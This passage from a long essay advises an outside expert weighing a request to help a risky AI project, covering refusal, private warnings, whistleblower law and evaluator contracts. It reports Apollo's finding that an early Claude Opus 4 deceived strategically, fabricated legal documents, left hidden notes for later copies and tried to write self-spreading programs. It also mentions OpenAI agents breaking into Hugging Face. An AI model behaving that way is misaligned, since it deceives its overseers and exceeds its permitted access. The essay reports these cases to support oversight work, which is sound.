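A refusal achieves little if another expert is likely to help instead. If the team can ask nine other experts and each has only a 5% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37%, so the refusal has probably kept the team from getting help. The break-even calculation uses this estimate to work out the team's chance of success without the expert.

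So the excuse can hold even in a field where most people refuse, and it becomes doubtful only where nearly everyone does. Experts also influence each other, so the nine chances are not independent. A refusal that colleagues hear about can lower all nine, which is how signalling disapproval can slow a project.

In its teaching notes on Glover's paper, Pomona College (2021) describes a worry that people would use such arguments to rationalise terrible behaviour, and a suggestion that anyone who finds the arguments sound should keep quiet about them. An easier precaution is to expect an expert who believes that someone else will do the work to say who, and why that person has not already done it.

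### Doctors who informed but did not prescribe

A refusal can also make things worse if the people refused go ahead without advice. Doctors in Uruguay faced this problem with abortion, which had been a crime there since 1938, with exceptions that hospitals rarely applied. UNFPA's *Eliminating Maternal Deaths from Unsafe Abortion in Uruguay* (2011) cites estimates that women still had almost 30,000 unsafe abortions a year. Unsafe abortions caused 28% of the country's maternal deaths in the late 1990s.

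Some women were already using misoprostol, an ulcer drug that also makes the womb contract. It was much safer than alternatives such as swallowing poisons, but women had little reliable information about it. In 2001 doctors and midwives at the main public maternity hospital in Montevideo began to provide that information, and they later formed the organisation Iniciativas Sanitarias.

*Access to Information on Safe Abortion* (Erdman, 2011) describes the design. At a first visit, a doctor confirmed the pregnancy and its stage, and checked whether the woman qualified for a legal abortion. If she didn't, the doctor explained the risks of each clandestine method. For misoprostol, the doctor also covered the dose, the side effects and the danger of using it late in pregnancy. The doctor discussed continuing the pregnancy and adoption too, without steering her towards any choice. The doctor did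 not prescribe the drug or tell her where to get it. Afterwards, the woman could return for an examination, treatment of any complications, and contraception. Both visits were confidential.

In 2004 the health ministry ordered all public facilities to adopt the model, and a 2008 law confirmed it. Abortion remained illegal until 2012, when Uruguay legalised it on request in the first trimester.

An early evaluation, *A risk reduction strategy to prevent maternal deaths associated with unsafe abortion* (Briozzo, 2006), found no serious complications, only one mild infection and two haemorrhages that did not require transfusion. The programme's own later account, *Cambio en la relación sanitaria* (PAHO, 2012), covers 2,717 women who came for advice between May 2007 and July 2009. Clinics also saw 729 women after abortions in that period. Of these, 92% had taken misoprostol on their own, and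 94% of that group had no complications. But only about a fifth of the women who received advice came back. Staff followed up a sample of 94 and found that 50 had had an abortion and 20 had decided to continue the pregnancy, but could not establish what 13 had done.

Maternal deaths across Uruguay fell sharply. The counts in the table come from *Overall and abortion-related maternal mortality rates in Uruguay* (Briozzo, Gómez Ponce de León and colleagues, 2016), and the rate is calculated from those counts.

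| Period | Live births | Deaths from abortion | Abortion deaths per 100,000 births | Maternal deaths from other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 251,568 | 25 | 9.9 | 42 |
| 2006–2010 | 237,051 | 4 | 1.7 | 47 |
| 2011–2015 | 240,768 | 3 | 1.2 | 34 |

If the first rate had continued, about 24 women would have died from abortions in 2006–2010 instead of four. Deaths from other causes did not fall in those years, so general improvements in health care don't easily explain the drop. Neither does better record-keeping, because from 2005 the ministry actively searched for maternal deaths instead of relying on death certificates, which should have raised the count.

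It is unclear how much of the fall the doctors caused. The study had no control group, and poverty fell over the same years. Misoprostol might also have spread without them. *Advantages and Disadvantages of Medical Abortion, According to Brazilian Residents* reports that abortion deaths fell in Brazil because women switched to the drug by themselves, without any action by the health authorities. Leonel Briozzo, the lead author of both Uruguayan studies, also led Iniciativas Sanitarias and was a vice minister by 2011, so he was evaluating his own programme.

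A Peruvian clinic network copied the model. *A harm-reduction model of abortion counseling about misoprostol use in Peru* (Grossman, Baum and colleagues, 2018) followed 220 women who took the drug after counselling there. 89% reported a complete abortion, though 22% had needed a surgical procedure. Eight percent reported problems such as infection or severe pain, two women spent a night or more in hospital, and 27% did not follow the recommended regimen. The researchers lost touch with about half of the women who enrolled and had no comparison group without counselling. The study supports the claim that women can use this advice fairly safely, but it can't show how much the advice helped.

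Taken together, the studies make it likely that the advice saved lives in Uruguay, though nobody knows how many. This likelihood is a serious argument against refusing to talk to people merely because they are about to do something dangerous.

### What carries over to AI

If the Uruguayan doctors withheld the drug, women could still get it elsewhere and have the abortion. Fiol, Briozzo and colleagues (2012), in *Improving care of women at risk of unsafe abortion*, found informal vendors still selling it in a border town midway through the programme there. The invented founders also say that they will go ahead anyway, but they can only promise to start, and if their run keeps failing, they will never have a dangerous model. The argument that people will do it regardless supports advising them on their safety tests, which will otherwise stay poor, but not helping with (b), which may be the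 one thing they cannot get elsewhere.

The line between information and means was also less clear in Uruguay than it looks. Knowing the right dose makes an abortion both safer and more likely to succeed. That knowledge counts as know-how under the definition used here for AI, so the doctors supplied part of the means. They had a good defence, because a failed abortion can be dangerous and the advice that made the drug work also protected the patient. With an AI model, helping the training succeed can make the public less safe.

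The biggest difference is who bears the risk. A woman who took the wrong dose mainly endangered herself, and she made her choice after hearing the risks. (People who regard the fetus as a second patient would dispute this, and for them the approach was never acceptable.) The founders would be risking harm to strangers who have not agreed to it and may gain nothing. Erdman identifies neutrality as a principle of harm reduction, meaning that the adviser does not judge the activity itself. A doctor can be neutral about a risk that a patient takes with her own body, but that reason does not excuse an AI expert for being neutral about the founders' plan to release a model they have barely tested.

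The same difference weakens the case for confidentiality. The doctors could promise silence because keeping the secret put nobody else in danger, but an expert who promises it before seeing the invented team's records may regret it if they reveal a danger to others. Uruguay could also count deaths every year and change its policy if they rose, whereas an adviser to one AI project may learn that the advice was bad only from a disaster.

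The clinics' unthreatening manner is worth copying. Between 2007 and 2009, the share of surveyed staff who said they would report a woman seeking an abortion fell from 14% to 1%, and the share of women who named fear of being reported as a main difficulty fell from 58% to 40%. The surveys were small, but it makes sense that people bring their problems to someone who does not threaten them. An engineer on the invented team who finds something alarming is more likely to write to an expert who turned the founders down politely than to one who denounced them.

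### How to refuse usefully

A useful refusal gives the real reason. In 2026 Google also left a $100 million Pentagon programme for drone swarms, officially because it lacked resources. Tom's Hardware reported that internal records seen by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an ethics review. Anyone who believed the official reason would have concluded that the programme needed a supplier with more resources. Rotblat's story about his wife hid his objection in the same way, though he had little choice. An outside expert usually has a choice, and before signing any confidentiality agreement should check that it leaves them free to say that they refused and why.

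The expert's reasons should concern the project's safeguards, not its engineering. The expert can tell the hypothetical founders, "Nobody on your team can halt the run," which explains what is wrong without helping them train anything. For request (b), the expert should give only the uniform sentence that they do not advise on training runs.

It also helps to say what would change the answer. When Anthropic declined the Pentagon's terms, it specified the restrictions it wanted, so the Pentagon knew what agreement would require. The expert could tell the invented team that they will reconsider practical work on getting the model to refuse dangerous requests, the part of (c) that is easiest to justify, once the founders have named someone who can stop the run and shown who can copy the weights. The expert can check both conditions. Founders told only to "take safety more seriously", which the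 expert can't check, may simply hire someone with an impressive title. If nothing the team could do in 90 days would change the answer to (b), the expert should say so, or the founders will waste time bargaining. A plain no now is also easier for them to plan around than an adviser who helps and then withdraws.

Finally, the expert should give the team an easy way to get in touch. The letter could offer to read any report of a stolen model or an alarming test result within a day, free of charge, and could warn that the expert may pass on news of a serious danger. In Peru, 30% of women returned to the clinics for follow-up when they had to come in person. After the clinics began offering telephone calls as well, 77% of the women whom Grossman and colleagues surveyed had some follow-up. Women who answered a telephone survey were probably easier to reach than most, so the true gain was probably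 smaller, but providing a phone number takes the expert almost no effort.

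## Warning the project, the authorities or the public

An expert who refuses a request and explains why has already warned the founders, but still has to decide who else to warn and how soon. Investors and officials may be able to stop a project that its founders want to continue, and publicity can put pressure on all of them. But the wider the audience, the harder it is to retract a warning that turns out to be wrong. Many experts raise their objections only with the person responsible, as several scientists did before the first gene-edited babies were born.

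### The people who knew about He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, edited the genes of two embryos that became twin girls, born in October 2018. He used CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen point, to disable a gene that HIV uses to infect cells. The husbands in his trial had HIV, but a routine laboratory procedure already keeps fathers from passing on the virus, so the children faced unknown risks for little medical gain. Their descendants may inherit the changes.

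The experiment was much less secret than it first seemed. Ryan Ferrell, who handled He Jiankui's publicity, listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening before the news broke. Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) describes how some of them reacted.

Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped write a national report on gene editing, objected most strongly. When He Jiankui visited him in January 2018, Porteus spent at least half an hour explaining that the plan had no medical justification. He Jiankui sat silently with a flushed face, and Porteus assumed he had talked him out of it. But the trial had started the previous year, and a first attempt to transfer an edited embryo had already failed. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, also tried to slow He Jiankui down, hoping that a friendly relationship would keep him from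 doing something foolish.

Others objected but stayed in touch. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's company, told him he was risking the child's health. When Mello heard in April 2018 that a woman was pregnant, he replied that he was glad for He Jiankui but would "rather not be kept in the loop on this." Stephen Quake, who had supervised He Jiankui at Stanford, discouraged the experiment and then urged him to get proper ethical approval. Quake's reply to news of the pregnancy began "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"

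A few people helped. Steve Lombardi, a consultant, thought the technique too crude to use safely on embryos but approached investors about a company that would offer it. Ferrell also had misgivings, but took the publicity job because he thought the story would be enormous whatever he did. Two scientists sat in on the first meeting at which couples discussed consent. One was Michael Deem of Rice University, He Jiankui's former doctoral supervisor, whose lawyers later said he had not met the parents of the edited children. The other was the genome scientist Yu Jun, who said he had not known of any plan to implant edited embryos and that what happened in the room was not his business.

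Kofler (2019) writes in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* that the scientists who later spoke about these conversations defended their silence partly by saying they had been unsure what He Jiankui intended. Hurlbut thought that everyone should admit what they had known, and that people had been unsure what to do.

The universities did little to clarify this. Stanford cleared Porteus, Hurlbut and Quake without publishing any details of its review, so a scientist who hears of a similar plan can't look up what Stanford thinks Porteus should have done. Rice was still investigating Deem in August 2019. That December, MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) still described the accounts of American researchers and universities as "incomplete or equivocal."

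### Why private disapproval failed

A report in January 2018 might have come in time, because He Jiankui did not tell his confidants of a pregnancy until April. By November, a second woman was pregnant. The authorities acted quickly once the story broke on 26 November. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) reports that China's government ordered the team to halt on 29 November.

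A confidential report might not have had the same effect. The Harvard geneticist George Church believes the Chinese government knew all along, and two people close to He Jiankui said that he discussed the timing of his announcement with a local deputy mayor. Officials who already knew could have ignored a letter more easily than front-page news. But the university said it had been unaware of the research, and the hospital that had supposedly approved it said that the ethics meeting never took place and that the signatures on the approval looked forged. If either statement was true, one letter asking the university or the hospital to confirm the approval could have exposed the trial.

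Porteus objected bluntly, but He Jiankui lost nothing by ignoring him. Porteus could have asked him to confirm in writing within two weeks that he had abandoned the plan, and said that he would otherwise write to the university. Porteus would then have learned that he had not changed He Jiankui's mind. An objection becomes an effective warning when the expert asks for a specific decision, requires an answer, and makes sure the objection reaches someone who can act if the answer is bad.

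Private criticism can even help the person it is aimed at. At a conference in July 2017, He Jiankui listed Hurlbut on his acknowledgements slide after what Hurlbut described as one deep conversation. Hurlbut suspected him of using his name to gain credibility. The founders of the invented team could similarly use the name of an expert who had refused request (d) only over the telephone, so the expert should refuse in writing.

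### A warning the developer acted on

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that studies deception by AI models, to test an early version of Claude Opus 4. In most tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal above all else, then checked whether it would deceive or sabotage its developers to reach it. Anthropic included Apollo's conclusions in the model's system card, a public document describing its tests and risks. The early version used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs.

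Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy this version inside or outside the company.

Anthropic released a later version instead. The company attributed most of the behaviour to the early model's tendency to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up. During training, its engineers restored a dataset they had accidentally left out and made other changes, after which Anthropic considered the problem largely solved.

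The warning may not have caused these changes, because Anthropic's own testers had seen much the same behaviour. Anthropic also had no results from Apollo's tests for the final version, and judged from its own similar tests that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that the company had not brought Apollo back, but thought companies that admit no risks were far worse. Experts should therefore ask, preferably before the work starts, to test the repaired version if they report a fault.

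Apollo had several advantages over Porteus. Its client, Anthropic, had asked for the tests before deciding whether to release the model, could check the results, and had the power to withhold the model. Anthropic also published the advice, which allowed outlets such as Axios to report it (*Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail*, 2025). A less willing client could have kept the advice secret, particularly if the contract restricted what Apollo could publish.

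### Setting a deadline: coordinated disclosure

An expert who warns a project privately needs to know how long to wait for a response. Computer security has a standard practice for this, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker in confidence and sets a date for publishing it. The maker has until then to repair the flaw. Without a deadline, the maker could keep the flaw secret indefinitely and would have little reason to spend money repairing it.

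If the maker does not answer, or the flaw affects many companies, the finder can turn to a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which normally publishes 45 days after it receives a report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days.

In 2025 the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and several co-authors proposed adapting this practice to AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends similar measures, including standard report forms and centres that pass each report to everyone concerned. A shared centre is useful because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Testers who follow agreed rules in good faith would have a "safe harbor" protecting them from punishment for the testing itself.

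In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system for reporting AI flaws. They define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that let an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed. They compared 12 existing ways to report such flaws. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms had from seven to 53 fields. Their own form has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. Reporters can also download the report and deliver it themselves.

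FLARE-AI does not fit the invented team well, because it deals with models already in use and the team's model does not exist yet. The team's main faults are that nobody works on safety and nobody can halt the run, and no software update will fix either. The practices of writing down facts the recipient can check and setting a deadline in advance still apply. But the usual 90 days would be useless here, because they would end on the day the training run begins.

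### Reporting to officials

Officials can keep sensitive details confidential, compare one report with others and sometimes order a company to act. They are the natural people to warn if the founders don't answer, or admit a serious danger but refuse to reduce it. The expert should go to officials immediately on learning that someone is stealing a model or planning to use one to make a weapon, or if warning the founders first would give them time to destroy evidence.

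As of December 2026, American law gives little protection to an outside adviser who makes such a warning. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal. They give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

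State AI laws protect only certain employees, not outside experts. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that safety staff who suffer retaliation can sue their employer under California's act. A Utah bill would have given whistleblowers at AI developers a right to sue. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

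A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by protecting people who report a breach of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to the public. They could go to a regulator, the Attorney General or a member of Congress, and the company could not then enforce a confidentiality agreement against them. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

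The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support it but note that it leaves out many third-party evaluators. A tester employed by a firm like Apollo, rather than by the developer, would have no protection after revealing, for instance, that the developer had published only the favourable results. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The Supreme Court set a precedent in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), holding that a law protecting whistleblowers at public companies also covers the employees of their contractors.

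As drafted, the bill would therefore probably protect an expert whom the invented team hired directly for request (a), but not one who turned down all four requests. The second expert has no job with the team to lose, but may have signed a confidentiality agreement to see its records, and the founders could sue over a breach. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive is broader in that it covers self-employed people and contractors' staff, though only when they report breaches of EU law.

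### Anthropic's draft bill and the 72-hour duty

Another proposal would require some evaluators to tell the government about serious risks. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically review large developers and their models. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. To justify a suspension, the model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's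 escape from its developer's control.

A legal duty would help evaluators because a client could hardly blame them for obeying it. But if the 72 hours start only when the assessment is complete, an evaluator who discovers a danger in the first week of a six-week review could wait more than five weeks to report it. Critics are more worried about who the evaluators would be. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft sets no licensing standards and lets evaluators certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

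The draft is not law, and even if it were, it would probably not apply to the example project. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's June framework, on which the draft is based, covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The invented team earns less than $500 million, and its largest known cost is a training run of about $280 million. Its expert could still voluntarily follow a stricter version of the rule and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of noticing it.

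### The unilateralist's curse

If officials do nothing, the expert may consider going public, which one person can do even if many others have decided against it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. All of them want what is best, but each makes some random error in judging whether the step would do good. The decision therefore depends on the most favourable estimate, which is often too favourable.

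Suppose that five experts each know how an intruder could enter the invented team's servers, and that publishing this would do more harm than good. Each has an independent chance p of 10% of wrongly judging it harmless. For N experts, the chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

With 20 experts it would be 88%, although none of them had become any less careful.

Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that the experts share their evidence and reasoning, but this is not always possible, because whether to share the evidence may be what they disagree about. An expert who cannot consult the others can instead imagine that they have all seen the same facts and decided to stay silent, then ask whether publishing still looks right. In one worked example, the benefits of acting and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person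 can act, that person should go ahead when the estimated benefit is above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, for an estimate above 1.

Bostrom and colleagues give two examples from the history of nuclear weapons. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first told nobody. They write that he confided in colleagues when war broke out, and that this started the British bomb project. In the late 1970s the staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published it. The four governments thought to know the secret had all kept it. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim that either decision was clearly wrong. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies that independent action often does good, and quotes their concession that history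 does not clearly support their principle.

In both nuclear cases the information could help someone build a weapon, but a warning about He Jiankui's trial would not have taught anyone how to edit an embryo. The curse is therefore a strong reason not to publish a method or a security weakness on one's own judgement, since nobody can withdraw the information. It is a much weaker reason to keep quiet about how a project behaves. A false accusation can do real damage, but the accused can answer it and the accuser can publish a correction.

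The He Jiankui case also shows that large groups can disclose too little. If each of the 60 people on Ferrell's list had a 10% chance of reporting the trial to someone who could stop it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.9^60, or about 99.8%. Yet Science describes nobody on the list who asked a regulator or the university to intervene. Some people on the list supported the experiment or learned of it late, and the rest were probably not judging independently. People who see respected colleagues stay silent may conclude that nothing needs reporting or that someone else has already reported the problem.

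Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse is reversed when any one person can block a step. If five experts agree to publish a necessary warning only when all of them sign, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it unnecessary, there is a 41% chance that it never appears. It is therefore sensible to consult colleagues without giving each of them a veto.

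Staying silent is a worse mistake than going public when the warning describes the project's conduct without revealing a dangerous method, private routes have failed, and publicity could still change the outcome. Before publishing, the expert should ask one or two people who know the field and have no stake in the project to check the draft for factual mistakes and for details that would help an attacker.

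### Warning the example project

The founders have 90 days before they begin training, so the expert has to allow time for each recipient to act. Besides officials, the expert should write to the main investor, who can withhold money, and the company that rents out the computers, which can switch them off. The dates in the table are counted from the day of the first letter.

| Recipient | Include | Leave out | Move on if |
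|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | The faults, the repairs needed and a date for replying | Anything about why the trial runs fail | There is no adequate written reply by day 14 |
| Main investor and computer supplier | The same letter and the founders' reply | Ways into the servers | Nothing has changed by day 30 |
| Officials | The size and start date of the run, the security faults in full, and the correspondence | Guesses about the founders' motives | Nobody has acted by day 60 |
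| Public | The lack of safety staff and of anyone who can halt the run | Security faults and signs of how close the team is to success | |

The first letter to the invented team could read:

> You plan to start a training run of 2×10^26 operations in 90 days. You have no safety staff and no plan to protect the finished model from theft, and you have not shown me that anyone can halt the run. Someone who broke into your servers could copy the model, and nobody could get it back. I will review your safety tests, but I do not advise on training runs, and you may not name me as an adviser. Please tell me in writing within 14 days whether you will postpone the run until you have named a person who can stop it, shown in a drill that they can, and limited and logged who may copy the model. I would like to check these changes myself. If you do not agree, I will send this letter and your reply to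 your main investor and to the company that rents you computers. If nothing has changed after 30 days, I will write to the Commerce Department. I will not wait if I learn of a theft or of a plan to cause harm.

The expert should not mention a fee in this letter, because the founders could then mistake the letter for a threat meant to win work. The expert should also reread any confidentiality agreement before sending the letter.

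Because the run is legal, outside experts can't use the letter to the Commerce Department to ask for a ban, but they can ask officials to invite the team into the voluntary review of new models and to offer help with security. Members of Congress who are drafting AI laws may also want to know that a project this large can start without a security plan. California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents, including from the public, but it would have nothing to investigate until the run had begun and something had gone wrong.

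If nobody has acted after 60 days, the expert could publish a short statement:

> An AI company plans to begin training a model next month at a scale few developers have reached. It has no safety staff and has not shown that anyone can halt the run. I asked the company to fix both problems before starting, and it has not agreed.

The case for publishing this statement is weaker than the case for writing to officials. With a month left, publicity might discourage investors and recruits, or lead a legislator to call the founders. But a rival might also learn from it that the invented team is a serious competitor and cut its own testing in response. In the earlier calculation, even a slight cut could cancel the benefit of better safety work. The statement therefore leaves out the team's computer supplier, trial results and weak security. If the founders then name someone who can stop the run,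 the expert should say so just as publicly.

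## Setting the terms on which to assist

If the founders of the invented team answer the expert's letter within 14 days and accept its demands, the expert can begin the safety review. The expert and the founders should first agree in writing on what the expert may see and publish, and on what happens if the founders break their word. Otherwise, the founders could show the expert only the tests that the model passed, and then advertise the result.

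In the autumn of 2026, leading AI companies bargained over agreements of this kind with third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. Some were to become embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and studies how people might lose control of them.

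### The bargaining of autumn 2026

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to follow Anthropic's example. Later that month leading AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, committing themselves to independent evaluation without specifying how it should work.

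The companies asked for more in private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the embedded teams work.

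Both companies disputed this account in part. Anthropic said it had told familiar evaluators that they would control their methods, conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. The sources were anonymous, but Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

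More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for evaluators to have independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR, an evaluator, proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. According to Reuters, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers.

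| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | None named | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | METR | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

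An outside expert has far less bargaining power than METR when dealing with a large company, but may have more when dealing with a small one that badly wants the help. The terms to ask for are much the same.

### Scope

A written scope lists the questions the expert will try to answer. It prevents a client from steering the work towards harmless questions and from claiming afterwards that the review covered everything.

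OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors are narrow. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's tests of how models behave after their main training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed something broader. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the work but objected that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

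Goodfire's role is further from an independent review. It will use its tools for analysing models' inner workings to monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work may well make the models safer, but an organisation that helps repair a training run is assisting the project, and the public should not count it as an inspector.

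Outsiders can easily spot a missing scope, because the company announces an "independent assessment" without publishing the questions. OpenAI's footnote is better practice. The scope should also list what the expert will not do, because small extensions can otherwise add up, as they did in the American advice to France. If the contract said that the expert does not advise on training runs, the expert could more easily turn down the invented team's next question.

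### Access and time

Access terms prevent a client from choosing which evidence outside experts see. METR's terms at Anthropic are generous, and Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to METR's staff as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

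The exclusion of architecture could matter a great deal because developers currently learn much about a model's plans by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If a developer adopted an architecture whose reasoning people could not read, that choice would be both a trade secret and one of the most important facts about the model's safety. METR could complain that Anthropic had withheld something, but readers would not learn what it was.

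OpenAI gives its assessors access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

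Evaluators can miss important evidence when a company chooses what they see, as an inquiry earlier in the year showed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, researchers from METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to examine the records. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits, because they found gaps in the data. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so they would have written their report without those records if they had kept to the original timetable.

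Reading everything also takes time. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of the invented team's test logs shows the model deceiving its testers. For a 95% chance of finding at least one such log in a random sample, the expert must read:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000 logs

Reading 3,000 logs at two minutes each takes about 100 hours. The formula works only if the expert draws the sample, because founders who choose the logs can leave out the bad ones. The researchers at OpenAI had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement much worse than their own.

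In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a security consultant made a similar complaint about METR's team at Anthropic: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He added that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right that six people will leave much unread. The invented team is small enough that one or two people could review it properly in a few weeks if the founders hand over the logs at the start.

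A reader can tell that access was poor when a report does not say what the evaluators asked for and were refused. An expert should keep a list of refused requests and publish it with the findings.

### Pay and other business

Pay can bias an expert's findings as well as the decision to help. METR avoids the most direct form of this problem because donors fund it. It has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credit. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Donations can also create conflicts of interest, particularly if the donors hold shares in AI companies, so evaluators should publish their donors' names.

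According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI pays outside assessors in money or subsidised computing power and states that payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. This rule removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but the assessor still hopes for another contract, and OpenAI decides whether to offer one.

Other business between the two sides can matter more than the fee. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, a British AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic had formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A damaging report by Faculty could therefore hurt its parent company's sales. Faculty's chief executive told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports. He may be sincere, but readers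 cannot check whether Faculty softened any part of a report to protect Accenture's interests. Goodfire's position also invites suspicion, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, which counts in its favour.

The expert should ask the invented team for a fixed fee in advance, accept no shares or bonus, and promise to do no other work for the team or its investors until a year after the report. If a reviewer publishes a review without saying who paid for it and what other business they have with the payer, readers should assume that there is something to disclose.

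### Freedom to publish

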